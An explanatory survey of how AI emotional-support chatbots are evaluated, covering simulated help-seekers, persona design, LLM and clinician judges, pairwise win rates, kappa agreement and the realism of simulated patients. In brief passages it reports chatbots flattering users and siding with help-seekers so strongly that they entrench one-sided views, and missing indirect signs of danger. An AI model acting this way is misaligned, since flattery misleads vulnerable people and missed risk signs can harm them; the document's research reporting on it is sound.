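# Evaluating empathy and emotional support in AI dialogue with simulated conversations, clinician judges and pairwise win rates

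## What the method measures and how it works

People in distress now talk to chatbots, and the companies and researchers who build them need to know how well they respond. Much of the testing uses invented people. In one common design, two AI systems each talk to the same invented person, and a judge reads both conversations and picks the better one. Each system's score is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. The person who brings the problem, real or invented, is called the help-seeker, and the AI system or human who answers is called the supporter.

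Many people already turn to chatbots for emotional support. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 have asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help, as have almost half of those users in severe psychological distress. Of the young people in RAND's study who had sought advice this way, 92% called it somewhat or very helpful. RAND's researchers warn that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter, so satisfaction alone cannot show that the advice was good.

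*PAIR-SAFE* (2026) simulates help-seekers partly because of the ethical risk of testing an unproven system on real people in crisis. Crises are also rare in ordinary use, so waiting for them is slow. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company therefore also runs structured tests on cases chosen for their difficulty, and it cautions that error rates on those cases do not represent average use. Real conversations are also hard to compare because no two users have the same one, as the research organisation Transluce notes in *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026). If one system talks to a mildly worried student and another to a man having a psychotic episode, we can learn little from their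 results about which system is better. A simulated help-seeker can present the same problem to both systems.

### Empathy, support and de-escalation

Emotional support is the broadest of the qualities these tests are meant to measure. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, describe its aim as reducing a person's distress and helping that person understand and work through a problem. Empathy is only one part of this, because the supporter also has to find out what is wrong and, in time, help with what to do next. Liu and colleagues count a conversation as effective if the help-seeker is less distressed at the end. They then treat this as equivalent to identifying the problem, comforting the person and offering suggestions, but the two may differ. Although a reader can check a transcript for comfort and suggestions, only the help-seeker knows whether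 the distress went down.

Expressed empathy is the understanding and care shown in the words of a reply. A judge can score it in a machine's text because it doesn't depend on the writer feeling anything. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) divides empathic communication into six observable components. Under this scheme, supporters should validate emotions, encourage the person to say more and demonstrate understanding, and they should avoid giving advice, turning the talk to themselves and dismissing emotions. This conflicts with the older account of support from Liu and colleagues, who train supporters to make suggestions and disclose their own experiences. "I went through that too, and walking helped" would count for the supporter under Liu and colleagues' scheme but against the supporter under the 2026 one.

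Perceived empathy is the empathy a help-seeker reports having received. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with an AI system or another person and immediately afterwards rated that partner for emotional support, lack of judgment, confidentiality and quality of advice. Someone who only reads the transcript cannot provide this measure, but many studies of empathy rely on such readers, including the well-known 2023 comparison of a chatbot's answers with physicians'. Papers also define the term differently. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and AI supporters, uses "perceived empathy" for the impressions of outside judges.

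De-escalation means lowering a person's agitation or danger, but definitions differ on whether an attempt is enough. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England's health service, defines it as the use of techniques "aimed at defusing anger and averting aggression", which describes the supporter's attempt. A clinical paper, *Protocol for the management of psychiatric patients with psychomotor agitation*, describes verbal de-escalation as a process that brings the patient towards calm, and includes restored self-control among its objectives. By that standard, a supporter who responds well has achieved little if the person stays furious.

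The same reply can score very differently on these measures, as an invented exchange shows. A man writes that his brother has blocked his number, that he is parked outside the brother's flat, and that he will not leave until the brother comes down. One supporter answers, "That sounds so painful. Anyone would be hurt at being shut out by their own brother, and of course you want him to face you." A judge would probably score this high for expressed empathy because it names and accepts the man's feeling, but it is poor de-escalation because it also accepts his plan to stay. Another supporter answers, "Please drive home now. You can write to him tomorrow, when you've both slept." This reply clearly attempts de-escalation but shows hardly any empathy. If the man feels brushed off and gets out of the car, it would earn no credit on a test that scores how he changes. Because he knows a machine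 wrote the sympathetic reply, he may also find it hollow and rate its empathy well below the judge's score. Neither supporter has asked what happened between the brothers, which is where full emotional support would begin.

### The five steps

Madani and Srihari (2025), in *ESC-Judge*, automated the whole procedure, and their set-up shows each step plainly.

1. Write a persona, the description from which a model or a person plays the help-seeker. Madani and Srihari's program draws a source of stress at random from a list of about 50, such as a divorce, an eviction or a missed promotion. It adds an age, an occupation, some life events and traits such as how far the person trusts the process, and then checks that the parts fit together. They made 25 personas.
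2. Run the conversation with each supporter separately. The language model GPT-4o played every help-seeker, for at most 20 turns. The supporters were three models, each with and without guidelines from the psychologist Clara Hill's account of helping skills. These six versions make 15 pairs, and 25 personas for each pair make 375 pairs of transcripts.
3. Show the pair to a judge. Here the judge was another language model, o1-mini, which read both transcripts in full along with the definition of one skill, for example "empathic understanding". It judged nine skills in all.
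4. Record a preference: A, B or a tie. The judge gave each verdict twice, with the transcripts in opposite order, and if the two verdicts differed the result went down as a tie. This guards against a judge that favours whichever transcript comes first.
5. Aggregate. A win counted one, a tie a half and a loss nothing, and Madani and Srihari averaged these values over skills and personas. A supporter with an average above one half was the preferred one.

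Two transcripts can differ by chance as well as because of the supporters' strategies, so Madani and Srihari slightly overstate the case when they write that the differences stem solely from strategy. The model that plays the help-seeker generates its words partly at random, so even the same supporter would get two different conversations from one persona. Using many personas averages out some of this random variation, but a single pair of transcripts always contains some.

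Other designs change or drop steps. *HEART* has no live conversation. It took 300 unfinished support dialogues, had people and AI models each write the next reply, and showed the replies in pairs to human annotators and several LLM judges (language models used in place of human judges). The annotators had no list of criteria and were asked to choose the message that best continued the dialogue in a natural and empathic way. Because everyone responds to the same history, the comparison is cleaner than one between two separate sessions, but the design cannot show what the help-seeker would have said next. For the last step, *HEART* feeds the preferences into a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each system one number for its strength.

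### Comparing and scoring

Instead of giving a pairwise preference, a judge can give each conversation an absolute score, rating it on its own against a scale or a rubric (a written list of criteria). Transluce took this approach, using automated judges to grade 77 variants of AI models for 14 behaviours in conversations with 157 simulated users.

Madani and Srihari use comparison on the premise that it is mentally easier than absolute scoring, needs no improvised calibration and resembles the real decision about which system to deploy. Without calibration, a strict judge's 3 out of 5 may mean the same as a lenient judge's 4, so scores from different judges are hard to combine, but both judges can still say which of two replies is better. Comparison also helps when scores bunch together at the top of a scale. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* scored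 four AI supporters for validating emotions, and all four had a median of 5, the top of the range, so the medians could not be used to rank them.

Pairwise comparison doesn't measure how good a supporter is in absolute terms, so one that wins most of its contests against a weak opponent may still be unfit for use. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) reports both win rates and absolute scores for a model trained for psychiatric interviews and the untrained version of the same model. Psychiatrists played the patients, and 15 other psychiatrists, who did not know which model was which, scored the transcripts. The trained model won 46 of 60 matched pairs, or 76.7%. But on a 1-to-5 rubric of clinical skills it averaged 3.04, barely above the threshold for "satisfactory", compared with 2.32 for the untrained model, and it recommended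 comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 46.7% of encounters.

In the same study, the win rate was calculated from scores, not from judges choosing between two conversations. The researchers compared the scores afterwards and counted the higher one as the win. The 76.7% figure is also not specific to empathy. The largest gains were in taking the patient's history, and fostering the relationship was the only one of 18 skills without a significant gain. On this skill, the psychiatrists who had played the patients were more impressed than those who read the transcripts. They recorded rapport-building in 76.4% of encounters with the trained model and 56.4% with the untrained one.

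### Where the method comes from

Medical schools have long used people trained to act as patients. Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, introduced them as "programmed patients" in 1963. According to *Standardized Patients in Medical Education*, students had told him that they wanted to practise on someone before treating real patients. Each simulated patient learns to present a given illness and history in the same way to every student. *Minimum standards and development perspectives for the use of simulated patients* explains that "standardized patient" is the usual term in high-stakes examinations, while "simulated patient" covers teaching. *Simulated patients in medical education* lists advantages that apply almost unchanged to testing chatbots: the presentations are repeatable and predictable, examiners can grade reliably, and difficult scenarios become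 ethically acceptable. Schmidgall and colleagues adopted the format directly, with 32 psychiatrists as standardised patients, to avoid exposing real patients to an unvalidated system. Unlike pairwise win rates, which compare systems with each other, medical examinations typically grade each candidate with checklists or rating scales, and outperforming another candidate is not enough to pass.

The method's other source is ESConv, a set of support conversations that Liu and colleagues published in 2021. They hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and trained some of them as supporters. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. The training followed a simplified version of Hill's model, with stages of exploration, comforting and action. Liu and colleagues left out Hill's middle stage, insight, which means helping people reinterpret their feelings and behaviour, because they judged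 it too risky for inexperienced supporters. The help-seekers were also crowdworkers, but about three quarters of the conversations concerned a problem the help-seeker had at the time.

The finished set holds 1,053 conversations, in which the average intensity of the help-seekers' negative emotion fell from 4.04 to 2.14 on a five-point scale. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the support worked. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a fall of at least one point was one of the criteria for keeping a conversation, and no comparison group shows how people would have felt after 20 minutes of ordinary chat. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) adds that the supporters were trained peers rather than counsellors, and that the conversations are fairly short and are not crisis counselling. Benchmarks that build on ESConv, including *HEART*, share these limits.

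Liu and colleagues also ran an early pairwise test. Participants each talked with two chatbots in random order and said which one's support they preferred. A model trained on ESConv won 73 of 100 comparisons against the same model without that training, lost 20 and tied 7. Each participant was both help-seeker and judge. Later automated designs kept the pairwise comparison but split these roles between a simulated help-seeker and a separate judge.

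### Agreement and predictive validity

Once judges stand outside the conversation, it matters whether they agree with one another, and a raw percentage can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two clinicians sort the same 100 replies into safe and unsafe, and each calls 90 of them safe. They agree on 88 replies, 84 safe and 4 unsafe. Two people who handed out the label "safe" at random to 90% of replies would already agree on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

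(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 88% agreement is rather modest here. Madani and Srihari used kappa to build their rubric. Annotators tried the draft criteria on 50 pairs of dialogues, and any criterion with a kappa below 0.5 had to be reworded or dropped.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots in simulated conversations with troubled adolescents, shows why it is worth correcting agreement for chance. An LLM judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 decisions, but most of these concerned only whether a criterion applied to the conversation. On the 58 decisions about how well the chatbot had met a criterion that did apply, agreement was 0.66 on a chance-corrected coefficient similar to kappa. Chance does not explain the whole gap, because the two figures cover different sets of decisions, but the 0.66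 is the figure that measures agreement about the quality of the replies.

Judges may also agree perfectly on which system is better even if it does real people no good. Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts the outcome of interest. Suppose three systems have win rates of 70%, 50% and 30% in simulation, and each then talks with a thousand real people seeking help. If distress falls by 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3 points respectively, the win rates match the order of benefit. If it falls by 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 points, the system that won in simulation helped least, which agreement among the judges would not have revealed. Testing predictive validity therefore requires outcomes from real people, as in research on telephone crisis lines, where the helpers are human. Schmidgall and colleagues state that their own study, although it involved psychiatrists, demonstrates competence in controlled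 settings and not outcomes in real care.

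## Building simulated help-seekers and running the conversations

The help-seeker's side of a test conversation can come from a real conversation cut off before the last reply, a script written in advance, a language model playing a persona live, or a human playing a part. These sources differ mainly in how much the supporter's words can change what the help-seeker says next.

### Four sources of help-seekers

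A tester can also cut off a real conversation at some point and ask the supporter for the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, does this with anonymised conversations from an earlier model. The help-seeker's words are real, but as in *HEART*, the supporter writes only one message and the tester never learns how the person would have answered it. The history also contains another supporter's replies, and Anthropic uses this to make a harder test. A newer model continues real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other struggles, some of which Anthropic's older models handled badly, as if the earlier replies were its own. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. All three scored between 97% and 99% on single messages with a clear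 risk. Anthropic notes that the harder test measures how well a model recovers from a bad start, not how likely it is to respond well from the beginning. OpenAI similarly includes past models' undesired behaviour in long test conversations.

With a fixed script, the tester writes all the help-seeker's turns beforehand and the supporter answers them one by one, as in the crisis benchmark DistressBench. The supporter can build on its own earlier replies but can't change what the help-seeker says next. Every supporter therefore gets the same messages, but the test can't show whether a good question draws the person out or a clumsy one makes them withdraw. The script may also stop making sense. The line "No, I haven't told my wife" works if the supporter has just asked who else knows, but is baffling if it has asked about sleep, and a judge may blame the supporter for the confusion that follows.

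In a live simulation, a language model receives a persona, some instructions and the conversation so far, and writes the help-seeker's next turn. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) keeps the simulator's model, prompts and settings the same for every system under test, while the simulator adapts its messages to each system's replies. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, instructs its simulated help-seeker to speak tentatively and reveal little in the first turn. In live simulations, the supporter can influence almost everything the help-seeker says, but the tester can't be sure that the help-seeker will behave as the persona describes. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports that clinicians checked this for VERA-MH, a safety test with simulated users. Most conversations showed the intended level of suicide risk. Only a minority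 exactly matched the intended openness about it, but most of the others were off by one category. A live simulation also can't show that anyone felt better, because the model can only write that it feels better.

Live simulation and fixed conversation histories can produce different results for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on that model's August update, compares the new GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor on conversations about self-harm. With fixed histories, 93.4% of the new model's replies were acceptable, compared with 93.7% of the old model's. With simulated users who adapted and tried to provoke bad answers, the figures were 90.1% for the new model and 96.7% for the old one. Part of the difference between the tests may come from the scoring, since the live test counts every reply and the fixed one counts only the last. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses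 when it tried the new model with real users, so the simulation may have found a rare fault or one that few real users would provoke.

A human role-player gets a case description and improvises the rest. The supporter can influence the whole conversation, and the role-player can say how the replies felt, though someone acting distressed may experience them differently from someone who is distressed. No role-player can repeat a performance exactly, so results also vary by chance. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) describes how researchers moved from comparing replies with reference dialogues to human role-play, and then to simulators. It objects that human role-play is tied to preset scenarios, misses the dynamics of real conversations and costs too much to scale up.

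### ESC-Judge in detail

Madani and Srihari's ESC-Judge is a live simulation with more elaborate personas than most. After the program draws a source of stress, GPT-4o lists family situations and occupations that would fit, and the program picks from them at random so that the model doesn't always choose the most obvious ones. The program selects one to four past events in a similar way, first drawing from 20 types of event and then from 25 scenarios for the chosen type. It then draws behavioural traits based on Hill's textbook, such as whether the person is easily reassured or defensive, has friends to lean on, or has had a bad experience with therapy. A final consistency check is meant to rule out implausible combinations, such as an 18-year-old retired veteran.

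The check is not very strict. One published persona, a 27-year-old marketing specialist struggling with gender identity, is both "openly expressive of thoughts and feelings" and "emotionally shut down or detached". A real person can be both at different times, but the persona description doesn't specify when, so the model may play it differently in each session. The persona also comes with only brief instructions to focus on its problem, stay consistent with its traits and "engage in the conversation". The last instruction works against a trait such as defensiveness.

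Madani and Srihari capped sessions at 20 turns. They also trained a simple classifier to end a session when the wording of two consecutive messages indicated a farewell, so that the two chatbots wouldn't keep exchanging thanks and goodbyes. In testing, the classifier almost never cut off an ongoing conversation, but it missed about 30% of real endings. Those sessions could continue with pleasantries until the classifier caught a later farewell or they reached the cap. Missing an ending is the better error, since stopping a session too early loses evidence.

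The three models tested were GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The versions prompted with Hill's guidelines beat the versions without them in all three of Hill's stages (exploration, insight and action). The margin was smallest in the action stage, which Madani and Srihari suggest is because models readily give advice without being told to. The result is somewhat circular, because the prompt and the judge's criteria come from the same book. It shows that the judge can tell when a supporter follows Hill's model, but not whether doing so helps people.

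To check the LLM judge, Madani and Srihari had two PhD students compare 100 of the pairs on the same nine skills. The paper calls the students "PhD-level annotators" and does not describe them as clinicians. The match rates below leave out ties, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Stage | Skill | Judge matched annotators | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Empathic understanding | 91% | 79 |
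| Exploration | Encouraging emotional expression | 86% | 72 |
| Exploration | Exploring thoughts and narratives | 86% | 79 |
| Insight | Establishing trust | 84% | 73 |
| Insight | Assessing readiness for insight | 58% | 71 |
| Insight | Gentle challenges and interpretations | 76% | 88 |
| Action | Clarifying the desired change | 75% | 77 |
| Action | Ensuring readiness and collaboration | 77% | 83 |
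| Action | Brainstorming and evaluating options | 72% | 85 |

The judge did well on empathy but little better than chance on whether a supporter had noticed that someone was ready for a new insight. The paper's headline figures are higher for the later stages: 86% for exploration, 83% for insight and 85% for action. To get these, Madani and Srihari combined the three skills in each stage into one verdict per pair and then dropped ties again, which left only 27 to 29 pairs per stage. For insight, the judge matched the annotators on 24 of 29 pairs (95% confidence interval about 65% to 92%). This is too little evidence for the paper's claim of "human-level reliability". Dropping ties also removes many of the close calls, where agreement is hardest.

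### Same persona, different conversation

One pair of ESC-Judge transcripts shows how early two sessions can diverge. Both supporters opened with the same greeting to the same persona. In one session, the help-seeker answered "I'm doing alright", and the supporter said it was glad to hear that. In the other, the help-seeker said they were okay but added that it had "been a bit of a rollercoaster lately", and the supporter asked about the rollercoaster. A judge might well find the second supporter more sensitive, although it had done nothing different to get the better cue.

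After that, each message shapes the next. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), which covers testing of AI agents in general, resumed conversations from the same point with different user messages. Across 1,200 continuations, conversations drifted further from their original course when the new message was less like the original. Some of this drift reflects the supporter's skill, which a live test is meant to capture, since a supporter who asks good questions should hear a fuller story. The rest comes from random variation in the simulator's messages.

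Repeating the conversation several times with each persona helps to separate the two. Suppose a judge scores every conversation and we average the difference between two supporters. If the runs are independent, the uncertainty of that average is roughly

variance = (V + C / r) / n

where n is the number of personas, r is the number of runs per persona, V is how much the true difference varies from persona to persona, and C is the variance that chance adds to a single run. Take V = 1 and C = 3. With 25 personas and one run each, the variance is 4/25 = 0.16, a standard error of 0.40. Four runs per persona bring the standard error down to 0.26. But if we spend the same 100 runs on 100 different personas, it falls to 0.20. For an overall comparison, then, new personas are worth more than repeats, provided that someone can write enough good ones. Repeats are needed to find out how large C is,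 or to say anything reliable about a particular persona, such as a suicidal teenager.

A single run can be enough to compare two models overall but still be a poor guide to which cases each one failed. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models play personas, ran two GPT-6 models three times on the same tasks. For each type of task, a model's pass rate had a standard deviation of at most 2 percentage points across the three runs, but the runs agreed only moderately on whether the model had passed individual chat tasks (kappa of about 0.46).

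Running one persona four times also doesn't give the same evidence as running four personas once each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends sampling several answers to each question and comparing models question by question, and it gives formulas for standard errors when results come in related groups. In a test with simulated help-seekers, all the runs with one persona would form such a group. ESC-Judge collects two verdicts on the same pair of transcripts, which reduces random variation in the judging but not in the conversations.

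Some researchers run the more common types of patient more often, so that the average will resemble the real patient population. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), which tested AI therapists on 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems, gave the "Young Adult" type three runs at each of three stages of readiness to change and the "Chronic Severe" type only one. That makes sense for a population average, but it means chance affects the results for the most severe cases most.

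More runs also can't add human variety that the simulator lacks. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to answer survey questions many times as a given persona. The variance between its answers was about 12% of the variance that the persona left unexplained among real people. Averaging more runs gives a steadier estimate of how the model plays the persona, but it doesn't capture the range of people who fit the same description.

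### Counsellors playing people who are hard to help

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, suspected that simulated help-seekers were too easy on supporters because they explain their problems clearly and accept reassurance within a few turns. They recruited eight counsellors with doctoral-level training in psychology and at least three years' experience. Each counsellor played a difficult help-seeker, based on cases from practice, with three of eight Chinese systems, whose names were hidden. Seven of the systems were built for emotional support, and the eighth was Doubao, a popular general-purpose assistant. Conversations could last up to 100 turns. The counsellors then rated the systems on ten five-point scales and gave an interview of about 45 minutes.

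Averaged over the ten scales, the ratings run from about 1.7 for CPsyCounX, one of the specialised systems, to 3.3 for Doubao. Only three counsellors rated each system, and each played a different person, so a low score may partly reflect a harder help-seeker. Yang and colleagues rightly treat the numbers as descriptive and rely more on the interviews. The counsellors said that the systems:

- missed indirect signs of danger, or took them for ordinary distress or a casual goodbye;
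- took metaphors literally and recognised only surface emotions, overlooking, for example, a sense of unfairness;
- offered a little empathy and then advice, before they had explored the problem, and struggled to draw out people who said little;
- repeated stock phrases of validation and sided with the help-seeker so strongly that they could entrench a one-sided view.

The last complaint complicates tests of expressed empathy, because a judge who looks only for warmth may reward the replies that the counsellors disliked.

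Yang and colleagues also identified six kinds of behaviour from the interviews that make people hard to help: signs of high risk, low engagement, resistance, limited self-disclosure, unstable emotions and rigid negative thinking. They built a simulator around all of these except signs of high risk, because language models' safety controls interfered. We can therefore learn little about crises from their test. The simulator and a cooperative version of it each talked with 17 systems, using 50 cases, and an LLM judge scored the conversations. GPT-5.4 scored best overall with the difficult help-seekers, but even its empathy score fell by 38%, to 3.12 out of 5. No system scored above 1.54 for improving the help-seeker's mood.

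Part of that last result is built into the simulator. At each turn, it has a 30% chance of having to make the help-seeker's emotional state worse, whatever the supporter has just said. Over ten turns, the chance of at least one forced setback is 97%. Switching on only this emotional component lowered the mood score of SoulChat2.0, a specialised system, from 3.24 to 1.10. With every difficulty switched on, the score was 1.02. The counsellors' own ratings were much higher. They gave Doubao 3.67 for improving mood, while the LLM judge gave it 1.14 with the simulated help-seekers. The conversations and the judges both differed, so we can't tell which explains the gap, but the simulated help-seekers may well be harder to comfort than the people the counsellors had in mind.

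### Simulators that resist and hold back

*PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) makes disclosure depend on trust. Most simulators, including ESC-Judge's, put the whole persona in the prompt, so the model can mention a childhood humiliation as easily as a bad night's sleep. PatientAct puts only the basics in the prompt and stores the rest as separate memories, each with the level of trust needed to share it. Trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4 and moves by a quarter or half point, depending on the supporter's behavior and the persona. If the supporter asks about something the help-seeker isn't ready to share, the help-seeker may say little, change the subject or push back.

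Annotators with a background in psychology rated 80 conversations between a fixed AI therapist and either PatientAct or one of three older simulators. On a five-point scale, PatientAct scored 3.82 for resistance, against 3.15 for the best of the others, and 4.15 for overall realism, against 3.52. When Sabour and colleagues put the whole persona back into the prompt, the resistance score fell to 2.78, which suggests that hiding information from the model works better than telling it to be guarded. They also tested a version without the step that works out the help-seeker's emotional reaction and behaviour before each reply. The annotators rated this version lower on all five scales, but an LLM judge rated it higher on all five, so tuning the simulator to raise the LLM judge's scores could have removed a step that made it more realistic to people.

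PatientAct controls a general model from outside, whereas Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrain the model itself in *Beyond Compliance*. They used a language model to rewrite some of the clients' replies in 1,849 real counselling sessions in Chinese, adding resistance at points likely to provoke it. They then trained a small model on the result and refined it with feedback from counsellors on its reasoning and replies. The resulting simulator, ResistClient, cooperated in 61% of its replies, compared with 88% for Patient-ψ, an older simulator that works from a detailed persona. Counsellors also rated ResistClient the most realistic of four simulators, at 2.39 out of 3. Its training examples of resistance still came largely from a language model rather than from real clients, though counsellors checked the labels.

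Raters judged the realism of both simulators by reading transcripts. In *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients for 15 minutes each, using a patient profile that each participant had written, and rated the simulator 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity. This is a more direct test, although it measures how well the simulator matches a clinician's idea of a patient. Neither method shows that a more realistic help-seeker produces a more accurate ranking of supporters.

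The choice of simulator may affect that ranking. SoulChat2.0 and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3.2 each conversed with ResistClient and with the difficult help-seekers of Yang and colleagues. With the difficult help-seekers, an LLM judge scored DeepSeek-V3.2 higher for adapting its strategy (1.84 to 1.22 out of 5). With ResistClient, counsellors scored SoulChat2.0 higher for handling resistance effectively (2.14 to 1.93 out of 3). The criteria and judges also differed, so the simulators may not fully explain the reversal.

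## How simulated help-seekers differ from real ones

Simulated help-seekers resemble one another more than real people do, and most are easier to help. The evidence comes from depression questionnaires, acted conversations, smokers, and customers of airlines and shops, so it may not fully apply to people in crisis.

### Patients with every symptom

People with equally severe depression often have different symptoms. One can't sleep and has lost interest in everything, while another sleeps well but feels worthless. *The Average Patient* (2026) tests whether simulated patients differ from one another in this way. Its main instrument is the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which people rate how often they have each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The researchers had 17 language models fill it in as patients with mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe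 depression, and compared the answers with those of 41,714 American adults. They did the same with questionnaires on anxiety, trauma, eating disorders and other problems, using nine human reference groups in all.

The study compared only forms with the same total score, so that differences in severity wouldn't be mistaken for differences in symptoms. It measured variation by adding up the item-by-item differences between pairs of forms. Suppose one person scores 1 on all nine items, and another scores 3 on three items and 0 on the rest. Both total 9, but their forms differ by 2 points on three items and 1 point on six, for a distance of 12. By this measure, real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the models, depending on the model and the questionnaire. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms on at least 99% of forms. Only about half of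 real respondents with the same totals did so.

The paper's explanation, the average-patient hypothesis, is that a model given only a condition and its severity answers each question at the level typical for that combination. On the PHQ-9, a mild patient would then answer 1 to everything, a moderate patient 2 and a severe patient 3, for totals of 9, 18 and 27. A total of 18 is well above the questionnaire's range for moderate depression, which is 10 to 14. The models' median totals were 12, 17 and 25, so the typical "mild" patient described moderate depression. Some models may have treated "mildly depressed" as a diagnosis, for which 10 is the usual threshold. But when the researchers told two models only that daily life was mildly affected, at least 94% of the forms still scored above the mild range.

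The paper uses an inequality to explain why repeated runs of one persona add so little variety:

variety of the answers ≤ information in the persona + randomness of the single answers

A persona that names one of four severities carries at most 2 bits of information, and a single answer to a PHQ-9 item has at most 2 bits of randomness. The models' answers averaged between 0.29 and 0.73 bits, whereas those of real respondents with the same total scores had between 1.15 and 1.51. Adding random noise to the models' answers makes the completed forms more varied, but it largely removes the links between symptoms that occur together in real people.

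Richer prompts made simulated respondents more varied, but still well below the level of real ones. In a test of seven models, a one-line persona produced a median of 16% of the variation among real respondents. A biography raised this to 23%, and a statement that people with the same severity differ raised it to 29%. Showing the model five real people's answers raised it to 48%. The biography result matters for benchmarks such as ESC-Judge, whose personas have jobs, families and past events but no list of symptoms. Larger models in the same family did not reliably produce more varied answers. The models tested, which include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are older than the best current ones, so newer models might do better.

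Acting alone doesn't seem to explain the models' uniformity. The researchers used data from a study of university students who had filled in a questionnaire on 20 symptoms of trauma. Of these students, 69 had been injured, 46 had not and answered honestly, and 39 had not but were told that an injury would earn them a reduction in fees. This last group answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores (95% interval 0.75 to 1.03), while the ratio was below 0.37 for every model playing an injured student. People who feign an injury apparently still know that nobody has every symptom. The study is small and concerns injuries rather than depression, but it is a point in favour of human role-players.

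The most effective remedy was to take the symptoms from a real person and let the model supply only the words. The researchers gave five models real survey answers as private background and interviewed the simulated patients with a fixed script. Another model then filled in the PHQ-9 from each transcript. This method restored between half and two thirds of the variation in the original answers. Some of the loss came from simulated patients overstating mild symptoms. Five graduate students without clinical training read a sample of the transcripts, and they too rated most of the mildest symptoms as more frequent than the profile specified.

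These interviews also show how a test with uniform patients can fail to separate good interviewers from bad ones. Patients given a real profile lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms. An AI interviewer correctly identified 96% to 98% of their symptoms as present or absent, while one that always reported every symptom would have scored 81%. Patients given only a severity level lacked almost no symptoms, so an interviewer that always reported every symptom would have done just as well as the good one. A supporter that picks up on what is particular to each person could lose its advantage in the same way.

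### Too fluent and too quick to recover

In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) compared how simulated patients with depression talk with how patients talk in human conversations. They combined seven language models with two published patient-simulation methods, one of them Patient-ψ, and gave each combination profiles drawn from the human conversations. An AI therapist then talked with the simulated patients.

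The people in those conversations wrote 18 words per message on average, while the simulators wrote between 64 and 319. At any point in the conversation, roughly 30% to 50% of the people's messages were emotionally neutral, but after the first turn the simulated patients hardly ever wrote a neutral message or a simple filler. The simulated patients also recovered faster. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the people were still going over their problem without much reflection. By about turn 3, most simulated patients had begun to reflect on their feelings or describe a change, and their positive messages were increasing rapidly by turn 4. Testing with these simulators could therefore make a supporter look more effective than it would be with real people.

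Privacy rules make recordings of real therapy sessions hard to obtain, so the human conversations came from actors and crowdworkers. Real patients could differ from the simulators either more or less than these people did. The AI therapist may also account for part of the difference in pace, although replacing it with another model didn't change the findings.

Hoang and colleagues ranked the 14 combinations by their similarity to the human conversations. The simulation method often mattered more than the model, and larger models were not consistently better. To check the ranking, 20 mental health professionals read pairs of excerpts and chose the one that sounded more like a real patient. The majority agreed with the ranking in 92% of pairs (kappa 0.82), although individual professionals agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.43). The pairs were fairly easy to judge because the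 two simulators were always at least four places apart in the ranking. Several professionals said the less realistic patients were too polished and self-aware, and told a coherent story when a real patient would still be struggling to explain what was wrong.

Simulated help-seekers also make things up. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations about giving up smoking. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor draws out the person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. The researchers extracted 83 profiles from real smokers' conversations with an AI counsellor and used them to build two simulators, Profile-Only and Evoke-Sim. Profile-Only had the whole profile in its prompt, while Evoke-Sim revealed reasons for and against quitting only when the counsellor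 asked about them at a suitable stage.

An LLM judge counted the turns in which the client stated a fact that was missing from the profile. These made up 7.0% of turns for real smokers, 55% for Profile-Only and 47% for Evoke-Sim. The rate for real smokers is low partly because the profiles came from their own transcripts. Inventing a detail isn't always a fault, since the simulated client has to answer when the counsellor asks about a brother the profile doesn't mention. But if about half of the turns contain invented facts, two supporters who talk to the same persona may face rather different problems.

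Profile-Only also disclosed too much too soon, revealing up to 20% of its reasons, obstacles and possible next steps within the first few turns, far more than the real smokers did. Evoke-Sim disclosed these more slowly, as its rules required. If a client volunteers the answers anyway, a counsellor who asks good questions has little advantage over one who asks none.

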